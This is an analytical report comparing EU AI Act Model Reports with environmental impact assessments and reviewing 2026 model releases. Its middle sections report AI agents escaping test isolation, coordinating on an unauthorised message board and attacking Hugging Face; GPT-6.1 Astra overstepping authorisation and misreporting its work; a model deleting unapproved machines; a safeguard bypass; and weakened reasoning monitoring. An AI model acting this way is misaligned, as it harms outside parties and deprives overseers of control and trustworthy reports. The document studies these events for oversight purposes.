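| 1–26 February | External tests, lasting 20 business days |
| 15 February | Last day for final approval of the Framework |
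| 1 March | Release, with the Model Report due by then |
| 22 March | Latest date for the full report if the developer qualifies for a delay |
| About 1 September | Updated report, if the model has changed and is still among the company's most capable |

A developer can delay its full report by up to 15 business days only if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. It must also send an interim report straight away, with its reasons for proceeding and any material changes in the risks. The AI Office would then have the company's argument on release day but might wait three weeks for the test results behind it. By then many thousands of people could be using the model. The public, by contrast, can read and comment on an EIA report before the decision on the project.

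Developers must give the AI Office the report without redactions, except where a national security law that applies to them requires redactions. This exception could matter for American companies if, for example, their government classified the details of a test on nuclear weapons.

A developer must update the report when it has reason to believe that the report's justification no longer holds. The Code's examples include a serious incident, a near miss, access to new tools, and better test methods that make the old results look unreliable. If the developer changes the model, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change. Otherwise it has "a reasonable amount of time". Each update must list what changed and why, which would let the AI Office follow a developer's judgement of one model over several years.

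Only a company's most capable models need six-monthly report updates. A company can skip them if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer for every risk. These exceptions are sensible, since a new report on an unchanged model would mostly repeat the old one. But circumstances can change even when the model does not, for instance if criminals find a new use for it, and the developer then has to notice this through its own monitoring.

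### What the public may see

The AI Act requires the AI Office to keep what it receives confidential. Developers who sign the Code promise to publish a summary of each Model Report, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Code does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so in practice the developer decides first. It may remove from the summary anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and it need not publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

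| Subject | What the AI Office receives | What a published summary must include |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | All relevant results, with methods, scoring and random samples | High-level description of the assessment's results |
| Safeguards | Every safeguard and its limitations | High-level description |
| Reasons for proceeding | Detailed justification, and conditions under which it would fail | No specific requirement |
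| External evaluators | Available reports, and an explanation of why the developer chose them | No specific requirement |
| Plans for the next six months | High-level description | No specific requirement |

Security concerns justify withholding only a small part of a Model Report. A full account of how testers got a model to help with a pathogen would be useful to anyone planning to try it. An EIA report on a quarry contains nothing so dangerous. But a developer could publish its reasons for proceeding, its safety margins and the conditions that would lead it to reconsider without creating that risk.

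Developers can publish more than the minimum. The Code allows them to deliver the whole Model Report through a public link, and several publish long system cards, which describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Outsiders have to grade AI reporting from these cards and any published summaries. The quality of a system card does not prove whether the Model Report was thorough or followed the Code.

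### Who has signed

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, the day before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect. By September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, and it is unclear why the number had fallen. The 21 include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. The rest are mostly less well known, such as Aleph Alpha, Cohere and Pleias. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the Model Report.

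Which companies signed matters more than how many, because most of the signatories do not build models that the chapter covers. In July 2025 the drafters named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of covered models, and all three developers have signed.

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*, a law firm's guide to the Code. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is not on the list of signatories either. The AI Act still binds companies that do not sign, so they have to show by other means that they assess and reduce the risks of their models. They do not have to write a Model Report in the Code's form, which will make it harder for the AI Office to compare their models with those of signatories.

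The European Commission promised in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that its enforcement for signatories would focus on whether they follow the Code. UGGC Avocats describe this benefit as a presumption that signatories comply with the Act, but according to the Code itself, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company could therefore submit a complete Model Report and still break the law if its safeguards were inadequate.

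### How published documents score

The broadest scores come from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual index that rates AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models and practices. Scores improved in 2024, but the average fell by 18 points, or almost a third, in 2025.

An average score can drop because the questions get tougher or a few secretive companies are added, even if no company becomes more secretive. The researchers interpret this drop as a decline in transparency. Comparing the same developers on the same questions in both years would test that interpretation, as matched pairs did for British EIA reports.

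Companies were relatively good at disclosing that they had evaluated their models' abilities and risks. The researchers singled out four weaker areas: how companies did the testing, what role outsiders had, whether anyone could reproduce the results, and whether the test material overlapped with the training data. A reader of a typical document would learn that the developer had run a test, and perhaps the score, but would struggle to judge how far to trust the score. EIA reports had much the same pattern.

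Overlap between training and test data is the least obvious of these weaknesses. Suppose a model saw 20 of a test's 100 questions, with answers, during training. If it remembers all 20 and can solve half of the other 80, it scores 60%, although its real ability is nearer 50%. In a test of dangerous knowledge, this error at least makes the model look more dangerous than it is, but in a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests, it makes the model look safer, because the model was trained on the same requests the testers use.

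The Code deals with all four weak areas. It requires evaluations that others could reproduce, lists keeping test questions out of the training data as an example of good practice, and requires developers to explain their scoring and their choice of evaluators. If signatories follow it, Model Reports should be better than published documents in the areas where those are weakest. So far, only the AI Office can check whether they are.

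The index scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, and all five finished in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid a conspicuously low rank but gain little from being highly transparent. Swedish EIA consultants similarly told Kågström that they aimed for the level authorities would accept. The researchers' explanation is only a hypothesis, and confirming it would take several years of index results that show companies adjusting to the ranking. Kevin Klyman, a member of the index team, began a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores.

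A transparency score also measures disclosure rather than safety, so a company that admitted to weak safeguards could score higher than one with excellent safeguards and no documentation. The Lee and Colley checklist has the same limitation.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, is a narrower checklist for how developers report tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. It has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it because developers had no common standard and their reports often gave outsiders too little information to judge the quality of the tests. They intended it for developers writing reports and for people grading them, which is how the Manchester researchers used theirs.

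*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) applied the checklist to three reports on leading models from spring 2025. All three came out before the checklist existed, so the developers could not have tailored them to it. The reports are a fair baseline for measuring later improvement, but three are too few to estimate a pass rate. According to the study, several developers already share many details of their tests privately with government institutes. Public reporting would let a wider range of experts spot mistakes in the methods.

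The transparency index measures what companies disclose, and the STREAM checklist measures whether they explain a test properly. Neither grades the decision to release a model, so a reviewer using either could give full marks to a document whose results did not support its conclusion. Nobody appears to have graded a sample of system cards against the Code's list the way Barker and Wood graded EIA reports from eight countries. Scores from 2026 are also hard to find.

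### One system card against five of the Code's items

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, shows what such grading would involve. Martino Lena discusses two of its passages, which relate to five of the Code's items.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, so when the model declines a task in a capability test, testers cannot tell whether it was unable or unwilling. In the passage on test scores, OpenAI reports that it counted refusals as successes, which assumes the model could have done every task it refused.

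The choice can make a large difference. Suppose a model attempts 100 dangerous tasks, completes 30, fails 50 and refuses 20:

| How testers treat refusals | Score |
|---|---|
| As failures | 30% |
| Left out of the total | 37.5% |
| As successes | 50% |

If the developer's limit were 40%, the model would be under it by two methods and over it by the third. OpenAI's method is the cautious one because it can only overstate the danger. Martino Lena accepts that the choice is defensible but objects that the card presents it as a technical detail, when it is a decision about which mistake the company would rather make.

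The other passage is about monitoring. Developers read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, partly to catch harmful plans. The card reports that this had become harder and less reliable with Astra. OpenAI released the model anyway, relying mainly on its alignment (how dependably it does what its developers intend), and said it would accept no further loss of this kind.

| Item in the Code | What the Astra card contains, according to Martino Lena | Assessment |
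|---|---|---|
| How the developer scored its tests | Refusals count as successes | Met on this point |
| Drawing out the model's full ability | The same rule guards against underestimating it | Partly met, because the score cannot show what the model would do if it complied |
| Changes that make safeguards less effective | Monitoring the model's reasoning became harder and less reliable | Met on this point |
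| Why the risk is acceptable | The model's alignment is the main safeguard | A reason, but a hard one to verify |
| When that justification would no longer hold | OpenAI will not accept further loss | A condition, but usable only with a measure and a limit |

OpenAI did best at admitting a problem, one that the Code gives as an example of something the AI Office needs to know about. It did less well on the two items that concern the decision. A model's alignment is difficult to verify, and harder once monitoring has become less reliable, so OpenAI was relying more on alignment as a safeguard just as it became less able to check it. The promise to accept no further loss lacks a figure, as did the toad survey for the Limfjord motorway.

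This exercise relies on one critic, who chose the passages to make an argument, and it covers only five items of a much longer list. OpenAI may also have sent the AI Office a better explanation than it published. A full grading would need at least two people to read the whole card separately, as the Manchester method requires, and then grade other developers' cards the same way.

Martino Lena wants the next version of the Code to include a public list, drawn up by the AI Office, of the points at which developers make such choices. Each developer would have to state what it decided at each point and on what principle. The list would not tell developers how to count refusals, but it would let the AI Office see that, say, four companies count them as successes and one leaves them out. She argues that the Code currently leaves developers to decide what counts as relevant. That criticism is a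 little too harsh, since the Code already requires an account of how each test was scored, but a common list would make the answers comparable and outliers quicker to spot.

### What the AI Office has said

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. It can now demand documents, run its own tests on a model and ask for corrective measures. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), which carries a report by the news agency dpa, puts the maximum fine for inadequate safeguards at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be €600 million.

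The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so 24 August is more likely. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the supervision before the requests as very cooperative.

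One set of requests covered safety, security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It went to the roughly ten companies with the most advanced models, EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in an interview reported in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. They included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. Another set, on copyright and training data, went to about 20 companies. Virkkunen said the Commission also sent guidance on how to do external evaluations, because evaluating these models is so difficult.

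The safety questions overlap heavily with what a Model Report is supposed to contain. For Chinese companies that have not signed the Code, the reason is simple: the AI Office had no Model Reports from them. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the overlap could mean that their reports left gaps, that the AI Office wanted answers in a form it could use in a formal case, or that it asked everyone the same questions for fairness. The Commission has not published the questions or the answers, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

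In October the AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had attacked other organisations during tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the AI Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened in the attack on the software platform Hugging Face.

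That answer exposes a gap in the Model Report. The Code requires developers to assess risks throughout a model's development, but the report is due only on release. An unreleased model that escaped from a test in July and was released in September could have caused serious harm two months before the AI Office received its Model Report. Until then, the office would have to rely on incident reports, which the Code requires within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

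By early December 2026 the AI Office did not appear to have said publicly how many Model Reports it had received, how complete they were, or whether it had sent any back. Its published statements concern the requests for information, the evaluators and the signatories. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Office briefed the AI Act Advisory Forum, a body representing companies and civil society, on its enforcement on 16 November.

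The number of reports is probably manageable. If ten developers each released four covered models a year and updated the report on their best model twice, the AI Office would receive about 60 reports and updates, a little more than one a week. But each could run to hundreds of pages of specialist material, and reviewers would have to judge whether a company's tests had missed something. The chapter's drafters wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and its AI Act team to 200, with better pay and faster recruitment. They thought the office's staff were exceptional but too few, and always working to urgent deadlines.

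The office has other sources of information. According to Mätzler, it has set up a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build products on other developers' models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. An employee who knows that a Model Report left out a bad test result can now tell the office. EIA consultants who slant a finding have rarely had to worry that a colleague would report it to a specialist regulator.

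The Dutch commission publishes how many of the EIA reports it reviews lack essential information, and the AI Office could do the same without revealing anything confidential. Each year it could publish how many Model Reports arrived, how many were late, and which items were most often missing. This would give outsiders their first evidence of whether developers follow the Code. It would also show each developer where its competitors were falling short, which is an easy way to raise the standard they all aim for.

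## AI releases in 2026: what assessment changed, and how its risk judgements held up

The AI Office keeps Model Reports confidential, but anyone can see whether an AI developer released a model, limited it or held it back. OpenAI and Anthropic made or planned at least eight major releases between April and October 2026. Five of them came with new restrictions, came late or did not happen. The developers' own tests prompted most of these decisions, and a US government order prompted the only suspensions. Later events showed that OpenAI had been right to warn before release that one model tended to overstep its instructions, but had underestimated how much harm this could do.

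### Eight releases

The list covers OpenAI's main releases from GPT-5.5 onwards and the two models Anthropic released in June. A restriction counts only if it was new with that release, because OpenAI carries many safeguards over from one model to the next.

| Release | Date in 2026 | What happened | Main reason reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April | No change reported | None |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Heavier safeguards than earlier models; offline from 12 June to 1 July | Anthropic's own assessment, then a US government order |
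| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | Selected partners only; offline from 12 June, partly restored after 26 June | Anthropic's own assessment, then a US government order |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 9 July | Limited preview first; riskiest functions for vetted organisations only | OpenAI's tests |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, new versions | August | No new change reported | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Delay; strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers only | OpenAI's tests, and an incident |
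| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | September | No change reported | None |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Withheld | OpenAI's tests |

Three releases apparently went as planned, three had new restrictions from the start, one was both late and restricted, and one did not happen, so five of the eight (63%) changed. Counting the 12 models separately gives seven out of 12 (58%). Both figures resemble the share of British projects that changed during EIA, which was between one half and two-thirds. However, the EIA studies counted changes as small as a farmer moving a slurry tank, while this list leaves out changes that customers would not notice, such as an extra round of training to make a model refuse more requests. If researchers could see those changes, the AI share might be close to 100%.

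Some of the five may not be changes. OpenAI described the GPT-5.6 preview as a period of further testing before a broader release, and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the company planned to reserve the riskiest functions for vetted organisations. But software companies also run previews for commercial reasons, and OpenAI may have planned one from the start.

The list is also too short and too selective to give a reliable rate. It omits Anthropic's other models and every other developer, and it includes Fable 5 partly because the suspension made it famous. For OpenAI alone, the share is three out of six. With one model in eight withheld, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 53%. The reasons come mostly from the developers, who would rather credit caution than admit that engineering problems delayed a model.

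### GPT-6 Astra: delayed and restricted

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level for cyber-attacks. This is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for severe risks. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target from a general instruction. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company reached this view the night before, after a few days of tests. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls.

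By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen some of that material in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, and also found two flaws that were not publicly known. Building a new test was good practice, because developers usually disclose little about the overlap between tests and training data.

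OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. Only a small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions at first, and a programme for people who defend computer systems was to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also mistake other customers' legitimate work for an attack. For companies using the model through their own software, the task would then stop.

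Internal tests led to the restrictions but were not the only cause of the delay. In July, agents in one of OpenAI's evaluations attacked Hugging Face. Agents are AI models that carry out tasks with tools, such as a web browser, without a person directing each step. Astra was not involved in the attack, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards. OpenAI's account doesn't include an original release date, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was, or how much of it was due to the tests and how much to the incident.

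OpenAI released the system card with the model, after making these decisions. Most British developers who changed their projects also did so before publishing the EIA report. A report can still improve a decision if testers know they will have to explain their tests, but Astra's record gives no direct evidence of this.

OpenAI also concluded that Astra was its best-behaved model to date, though outside tests have since made that less certain. OpenAI put decoys in some very hard hacking tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

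The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, found in simulations that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Such an attack reaches a victim through software the victim relies on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives rates of 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off.

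Both results could be correct. OpenAI modelled its decoy test on the July attack, so a model could learn to avoid that kind of misconduct and still misbehave in an unfamiliar setting. Completing an attack also takes skill, and Astra is far more skilled than Sol, so it may complete more attacks even if it starts fewer. Customers could not consider AISI's results when the model came out, because they became public more than three weeks later.

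### GPT-6.1 Astra: withheld

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of an assessment stopping a release. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. The company's tests had found that the model sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised, including by using outside tools when that was unsafe, and did not always accurately report what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

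The model had also improved by giving up on difficult tasks less often. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to make a model persistent without making it overstep. If a user asks an agent to update a budget and one of the files is locked, a good model asks for access. A model that gives up too easily stops at the locked file, and an overly persistent one finds a colleague's password, opens the file and reports that the budget is finished.

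OpenAI had other reasons to hold the model back. It might have been a poor product regardless of safety, since customers don't want an assistant that misreports its own work. The company was also under scrutiny for several incidents, and days earlier had paused much of the work on its most capable models. But I think its own tests were the main reason, because they revealed the faults and OpenAI then gave up a launch that would have been due within weeks.

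OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra but may yet release a corrected version, since it said it would look for the cause of the problems and keep refining the underlying model. Customers still had new models to use, because GPT-6 Astra and the smaller Sol and Luna had already come out in September (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

The public knows about the decision to shelve the model because OpenAI's staff explained it to a newspaper. A researcher who used system cards to count changes would miss a shelved model, just as the Danish county files left out most of the changes made before an application.

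### Claude Fable 5: suspended by the US government

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use. Mythos has fewer, so Anthropic gave it only to selected partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The government's letter did not specify the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

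Fable was offline for about 18 days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on less capable models, including one from OpenAI and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Many of them found the same flaws, and every model tested, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the suspension prevented very little harm, since an attacker could have used any of the others. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. According to Anthropic's summary, the US Commerce Department's testing centre tried both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extremely strong.

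The government did not have the results of those comparisons when it acted, and officials might reasonably have worried that a bypass with a harmless result could lead to a harmful one. But they could have asked for the results first, since Anthropic had already been working closely with the government for weeks.

The suspension led Anthropic to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests. It now blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it does not show how well Fable would resist a different one.

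On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos for selected organisations, citing "significant progress" in the negotiations, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses.

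Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The government used export controls and acted after the release, so its approval only resembled development consent. It also gave few reasons, unlike an authority refusing a project under the EIA Directive.

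Anthropic thinks part of the problem was that nobody had agreed how to judge the severity of a bypass. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale based on four questions: how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first two. EIA reports rarely explain clearly why they call an impact significant, so agreeing on the questions in advance would be an improvement. But companies would be scoring weaknesses in their own products, so governments would need to be able to check the scores.

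Fable and Mythos are the only releases on the list that a government clearly changed. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August, and no developer appears to have said that the Office or a Model Report changed any of the eight releases.

### Checking the GPT-5.6 system card against July's incident

The July attack on Hugging Face makes it possible to audit OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, as researchers have audited EIA predictions.

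OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cyber-attacks, one level below Critical. In its tests, the model found flaws and parts of attacks in widely used, well-protected software, but could not complete an attack without help. OpenAI also reported that Sol went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5, although "absolute rates remain low". In one example, a user allowed Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it deleted three others without asking. OpenAI suspected that Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning effort was part of the cause.

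When the card came out, OpenAI was already running the internal test of hacking skills that led to the attack. It had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and mostly from one another, but they found ways around both restrictions. By 11 July they were breaking into Hugging Face, looking for ways to pass the test.

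On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) first attributed the attack to a combination of models including Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gives the main role to the unreleased model, an internal research model similar in scale to Sol. Sol agents reproduced one of the break-in methods and copied some private test data to a public page.

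METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation the same day. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

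| Judgement in the July card | What happened | How it held up |
|---|---|---|
| Sol could not complete attacks on well-protected targets by itself | Agents running on a similar-sized model did much of this as a group; Sol agents had a smaller part | Not disproved for Sol, but the tests missed what a group could do |
| Sol oversteps more often than GPT-5.5, but rarely | Sol agents joined an attack on another company | Right about the tendency, too reassuring about the harm |
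| Persistence at high effort probably contributes | Agents using very high effort kept working on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved | Right |
| Safeguards for customers reduce the risk enough | OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the test | Not tested by the attack |

OpenAI has kept its rating. On 7 August it repeated that it had assessed Sol as High, and that month it gave new versions of Sol and Luna the same rating, with the same safeguards, according to its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. Whether the attack should count against that rating depends partly on whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target, a term in OpenAI's definition of Critical that leaves room for argument, much as "slightly" did in the quarry's groundwater chapter. It is also unclear whether the rating describes one agent or hundreds that share what they find. OpenAI's July tests used a lot of computing power and many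 parallel lines of work, but did not allow for agents on separate tasks organising themselves.

The statement about low rates was the most misleading, even if it was accurate. Suppose one run in 1,000 goes badly wrong. A user who starts one run has little to worry about, but a company that starts 1,000 has about a 63% chance of at least one bad run. If the agent in a bad run can then leave instructions for other agents, the original rate is no longer a good measure of the risk. In July, some agents hesitated because the attack seemed unauthorised, then carried on after messages from other agents.

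The card was much better on the cause. OpenAI's investigation found 198 tasks, out of the test's 898, that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that could not solve a task legitimately had looked for another way. The same persistence contributed to the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra two months later.

OpenAI also had evidence that it did not use. In late May, about six weeks before the card came out, one of its teams had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand the importance of this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The warnings concerned research models rather than Sol, so leaving them out of Sol's card was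 not necessarily dishonest. But they showed what similarly trained models might do, and a careful assessor would have wanted to know about them.

The outside investigators could not establish why OpenAI missed the warnings. OpenAI had asked them to examine only events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the explanation for May and June comes from OpenAI itself. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company was fairly frank, concluding that the failure was as much one of alignment as of security.

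OpenAI believes, from tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards customers had at the time would have prevented the attack. That may well be true, but only OpenAI has reported those tests. The claim also does not help with the next evaluation, because a company has to switch off some safeguards to measure the most a model can do. The test environment then has to contain the model, and in July it failed to. The research model that did most of the damage had no system card because OpenAI never meant to release it, so even a faultless card for GPT-5.6 would not have covered it.

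### Pauses and pledges

After the two-week pause that followed the July attack, OpenAI still held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, when new safety and security requirements were in place.

On 20 September, an agent in a training run that was supposed to be offline got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, Mint reports. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had added more precautions. In the earlier case, about eight weeks passed between the team's first sighting in late May and the discovery of the break-in. Monitoring had evidently improved, though the September incident was also much simpler.

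In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new policy Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's pledge to pause no longer applies when a competitor is close behind. The argument for this change is that one company's pause does little good if a less careful rival carries on and takes the lead. But a pledge is most useful when a rival is close, because the temptation to continue is strongest then. A company with a comfortable lead can stop without much risk of losing it, even without a pledge. The Code's rule on unacceptable risks still applies to Anthropic, but the company sets the limit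 itself.

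## Which EIA weaknesses to expect in AI model reports, and which design differences could prevent them

Years before the Code of Practice existed, researchers were debating whether AI assessments would repeat EIA's failures. Some of their warnings fit the Model Report closely, and the Code has dealt with others.

### Earlier arguments about copying EIA

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments Report* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) proposed that public agencies assess their automated decision systems through a procedure similar to an EIA. Canada has since required its government agencies to answer about 60 questions on any such system, and the resulting score places the system in one of four risk levels. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 38 assessment methods by 2021, with no agreement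 on what an assessment should contain.

Supporters of these schemes hoped that developers would think about harm before it became expensive to fix, and that the public would get a record of what developers decided and why. In *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Selbst (2021) doubted that the law could make companies think about harm early, but thought the record could still be worth having.

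Selbst, an American law professor, is concerned first about vague rules, because companies interpret them according to their own priorities. He draws on Lauren Edelman's research into employment law. The law banned discrimination without specifying what employers had to do, so companies set up personnel offices, appointed diversity officers and ran training courses. Judges came to accept these measures as evidence of compliance, even where workplaces had not become fairer, and this could happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

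An AI developer could respond to the Code in the same way. Suppose it must show that a model's remaining risk is "acceptable". Its lawyers want wording that will not embarrass the company in an investigation, and its product team wants to keep the release date. The company sets up a review board, the board approves the release, and the Model Report describes the board. The AI Office might then take the board's existence as proof of careful judgement.

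Selbst thinks the law should require some clear minimum outcomes. He thinks vague goals weakened American environmental law, because in 1980 the Supreme Court stopped judges from reviewing the substance of agencies' environmental decisions. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of the EIA Directive in the 2013 *Leth* case. The Code goes a little further by requiring developers to hold back models whose risk is unacceptable, but each developer decides what "unacceptable" means.

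He is more hopeful about the record, because a regulator that collects many incomplete documents can still learn which design choices cause trouble, and conscientious companies can raise the standard for the rest. This argument holds only if somebody compares the documents. The AI Office can, because it receives all of them, but outside researchers cannot.

*Assembling Accountability* (2021), by researchers at the American institute Data & Society, compares five kinds of impact assessment and emphasises who judges them. By its definition, accountability needs one party that must explain its conduct and another that can question it, pass judgement and impose consequences. In one of its EIA examples, the oil company Anadarko proposed dozens of gas wells in Wyoming, a consultancy it had hired wrote the statement, and the federal Bureau of Land Management invited comments and decided on the permit.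 The researchers do not call it accountability when a company judges its own assessment, however good the company's tests are.

They also list ways such procedures fail, including a judge without the power to demand changes, exemptions that companies can exploit, and so much secrecy that people cannot protect their interests. The AI Office has been able to fine developers since August 2026, so the Code's system has an outside judge with real authority. The warnings about exemptions and secrecy still apply.

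EIA was not well defined at the start either. Researchers at Data & Society credit lawsuits with gradually settling what counts as an adequate assessment in the United States. *A relationship and not a thing*, a 2022 paper, concludes that the main lesson of EIA is about how people can hold developers to account, more than what a report contains. Americans harmed by an agency's decision to accept an assessment can sue. Campaigners used such rights to make assessments consider how fairly environmental harm is spread across communities. The Code has 14 points on the contents of a Model Report, but it gives outsiders no comparable way to contest one.

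There is little direct evidence on whether AI assessments work. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, divided 38 students into small teams to assess an imagined video chatbot. Each team used one of three real forms, from the Canadian government, an American federal council or Microsoft. Half the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent to protect. Their average concern about this kind of AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale, though an hour's discussion without a form might have had the same effect.

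Five students who used Microsoft's form listed stereotyping among their main concerns afterwards, and nobody who used another form did. People apparently notice the harms that a form asks about. The Code names four risks, so developers will probably examine those closely and other risks less closely.

Six known weaknesses of EIA each support a prediction about Model Reports up to the end of 2028. By then, the AI Office should have more than two years of reports under its enforcement powers. The confidence level for each prediction is a judgement.

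### Reports that are only good enough

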